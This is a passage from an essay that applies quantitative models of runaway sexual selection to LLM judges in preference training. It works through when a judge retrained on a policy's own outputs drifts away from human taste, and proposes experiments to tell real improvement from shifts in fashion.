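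Russell Lande later turned the idea into equations, which Mead and Arnold (2004) explain in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection*. If z is the average tail length and y the average strength of the preference, then in each generation

Δz = ½ · G · β

Δy = ½ · B · β

Here β is the total pressure on the tail from survival and mate choice, G is the genetic variance of tail length, and B is its genetic covariance with the preference. The preference therefore changes by B/G for each unit change in tail length.

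Longer tails attract more females but make survival harder. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* gives the balance for one version of Lande's model:

z = θ + (b/c) · y

Here θ is the tail length that is best for survival, b is the strength of mate choice, and c is the strength of natural selection against other lengths. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.1, a preference of 1 supports a tail two units longer than θ, while a preference of 3 supports one six units longer. Both are stable resting points if tail length and preference are only weakly linked, and nothing in the model favours one over the other. Lande and Arnold (1985) note that, in the models of Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick, populations can drift between such points by chance.

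With a stronger link, any departure from the balance grows. If the tail becomes one unit longer, natural selection pushes back with an extra force of c. The preference also rises by B/G, which adds b · B/G to the attraction. The tail runs away if

b · (B/G) > c

With the values above and B/G at 0.3, the extra attraction is 0.06, which is less than 0.1, so the tail returns to a balance. With B/G at 0.6, the extra attraction is 0.12, which is more than 0.1, so the tail and the preference both change faster and faster.

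The basic model assumes that being choosy does not reduce a female's survival or fertility. If it does, the many resting points can shrink to one, sometimes a point with no exaggerated tail and no preference for it. But Mead and Arnold report that even then, later models can produce runaway exaggeration or endless cycles between longer and shorter tails. They think stable outcomes may be the most common in nature.

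### A judge that stays fixed

Applying these theories to trained judges is an argument by analogy, not an experimental finding. It does show what a developer might watch for.

A fixed judge would give the thousandth plain poem about a harbour the same score as an identical first one. Human readers might not. Suppose 60% of readers prefer plain poems to ornate ones at first, a gap of 0.41 points, and the gap shrinks as plain poems become more common:

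gap = 0.41 − h · (2p − 1)

Here p is the share of plain poems in what people read, and h measures how easily they get bored. If h is 1, readers become evenly split when plain poems make up about 70% of their reading. A fixed judge would still use the original gap, so with β at 0.1 the policy would write plain poems 98% of the time. By then the readers' gap would be −0.55, and about 63% of them would prefer an ornate poem. The judge's scores would no longer match readers' taste, even though the judge had measured their original taste perfectly.

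The value of h is invented. Boredom matters only to people who read many of the policy's poems, not to someone who wants a single poem for a wedding. Readers of safety instructions may prefer the same format every time. A fixed judge also makes it possible to compare rounds of training, because any change in its average score on the same requests must come from the outputs.

### A judge updated on the policy's outputs

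A judge that learns from the policy's own outputs is closer to Lande's model. Let y be the amount of ornament the judge favours and z the amount the policy produces, both measured from the level human readers prefer. In each round, the policy settles at z = s · y, where s shows how much it exaggerates what the judge rewards. The judge then retrains on a mixture of examples. A share w comes from the policy's outputs, which it treats as good writing, and the rest comes from human readers, whose preferred level is zero. The judge's new preference is

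y_new = w · s · y

Suppose the policy exaggerates the judge's preference by half, so s is 1.5. If half the examples come from the policy, an initial error in the judge shrinks by 25% a round. If 80% come from the policy, the error grows by 20% a round and is about six times as large after ten rounds. Errors grow when w · s is greater than 1, which is the same condition as in Lande's model, with s in place of b/c and w in place of B/G. When w · s is exactly 1, errors neither grow nor shrink, so chance errors from different rounds can accumulate.

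Throughout this process, the judge might give the policy excellent scores because both have moved in the same direction. Only a comparison with the original human standard would reveal the problem. The nearest experimental evidence is the spread of sunsets, which was faster when the researchers refreshed the teacher, but the critic did not change in that experiment.

A developer can also update the judge to penalize the policy's habits. Cai's critic, for example, had to pick out the expert's poem, so a habit that made the policy's work recognizable became a disadvantage. The expert poems also kept the critic tied to an outside standard, though it could still reward a policy for copying the experts' conventions.

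Penalising a habit could instead produce a cycle. Once Baldo's method drops its penalty for a word such as "galactic", the word might return if the underlying reward still favours it. Its use could then rise and fall much like the alternating tail lengths in Mead and Arnold's review, even if readers never got bored of it.

### A judge refreshed by people

New human ratings can correct a judge when readers' taste changes. If people tire of plain poems and start choosing ornate ones, a judge updated on their ratings can score ornate ones higher. But the policy may be causing the change in taste. A model used by many people can influence taste as the dog films did, by picking up a trend and spreading it further.

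Readers might come to like a machine's style because they see it often. New ratings would then reinforce the policy's habits, as in the runaway model. Readers might also tire of the style, or avoid it because they associate it with low effort, and their ratings would then push the policy in a new direction. Expert and public tastes could move in opposite directions if, for example, professional writers wanted their work to look unlike a chatbot's.

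Experts in the writing contest mostly rejected prompted AI prose, while general readers slightly preferred it. Nobody followed the same readers over time, so the evidence doesn't show whether anyone's taste has changed. The experts may have learned to dislike machine prose after seeing a lot of it, or they may have disliked its features long before chatbots existed.

People can also adopt machine phrasing without liking it. Participants in Padmakumar and He's experiment wrote less varied essays when they used a preference-trained model, but they might not use the same phrases on their own or enjoy reading them.

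If the copied-preference model applies to writing, readers will begin to lose interest in a phrase while writers still use it widely, which is a reason to measure use and liking separately. A judge retrained on what people write would keep rewarding the phrase, while one retrained on readers' blind choices between texts could detect the change earlier, especially if the developer recorded how often each reader used chatbots.

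If raters ask a chatbot which story is better, w rises without the developer knowing. Schaeffer's pilot with paid writers suggests this is a practical risk. The same could happen more slowly if raters choose for themselves but have learned their taste from machine text. The human standard in the equation would then no longer stay at zero.

### Where the analogy fails

An LLM judge has no social rank to protect, so status and counter-dominance don't apply to it directly, though they may apply to the people and companies around it. A company might give its assistant a distinctive voice to stand out from competitors, and users might drop a phrase that makes their emails look automated.

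A judge that sees one poem at a time can't get bored either. A developer could imitate boredom by showing the judge the poems a reader has recently read or by reducing the reward for repeated features. The developer would have to base the size of the reduction on how real readers respond, because a judge that rewards novelty too strongly could push the policy towards strangeness for its own sake, as the rise in Martindale's index might suggest.

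The biggest difference is that a developer controls the judge and can restore last year's version, which nobody can do with a country's taste. The developer can also change the judge for every user at once, whereas fashions in Acerbi's model spread through separate meetings. Central control makes it easier to stop a runaway judge, but it also removes the variety that comes from thousands of people changing their minds at different times.

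Training also has no automatic equivalent of the harm a long tail does to an animal's survival. Ornate prose may waste a reader's time, but that affects training only if the reader's response reaches the judge. The KL penalty somewhat limits change, but it limits good changes as well as bad ones.

### Improvement or just change

For some writing, an outside measure can help to tell an improvement from a change of fashion. If a new style of furniture assembly instructions becomes popular, a developer can check whether people assemble the furniture faster and make fewer mistakes, since a popular style can still lead to more mistakes. Poems have no such measure, so the developer can only test whether a preference depends on chance, familiarity or boredom.

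The developer could test for chance by using Music Lab's design, starting several training loops from the same model and giving each its own group of human raters. If ornate poems win in only one loop, chance probably contributed to the change. If they win in every loop, the cause is more likely to be something the groups share, such as a real appreciation of the poems or a common bias, for example toward whatever is easy to read.

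A second experiment could separate boredom with a style from the effects of familiarity or learning. Researchers would randomly assign readers to read mostly plain or mostly ornate poems for several weeks, then ask them to choose between new poems in the two styles without knowing their source. The readers would choose again after a few months without reading either style. If each group at first prefers the style it read less of, but the difference between groups disappears after the break, boredom is the likely cause. If each group prefers the style it read more of and still does after the break, familiarity or learning may explain it.

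If both groups come to prefer ornate poems and still do after the break, boredom and simple familiarity are poor explanations. The lasting preference would be some evidence of improvement, particularly if readers could point to things in the ornate poems that they had missed at first. It wouldn't be proof, because people can agree on a lasting preference for something trivial. To judge improvement, someone would still have to decide what the poems are for.

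These comparisons require the developer to keep the old outputs and the old judge. Readers can then choose between old and new poems on the same day, and the developer can check whether the judge's preferences have changed more than the readers' have.
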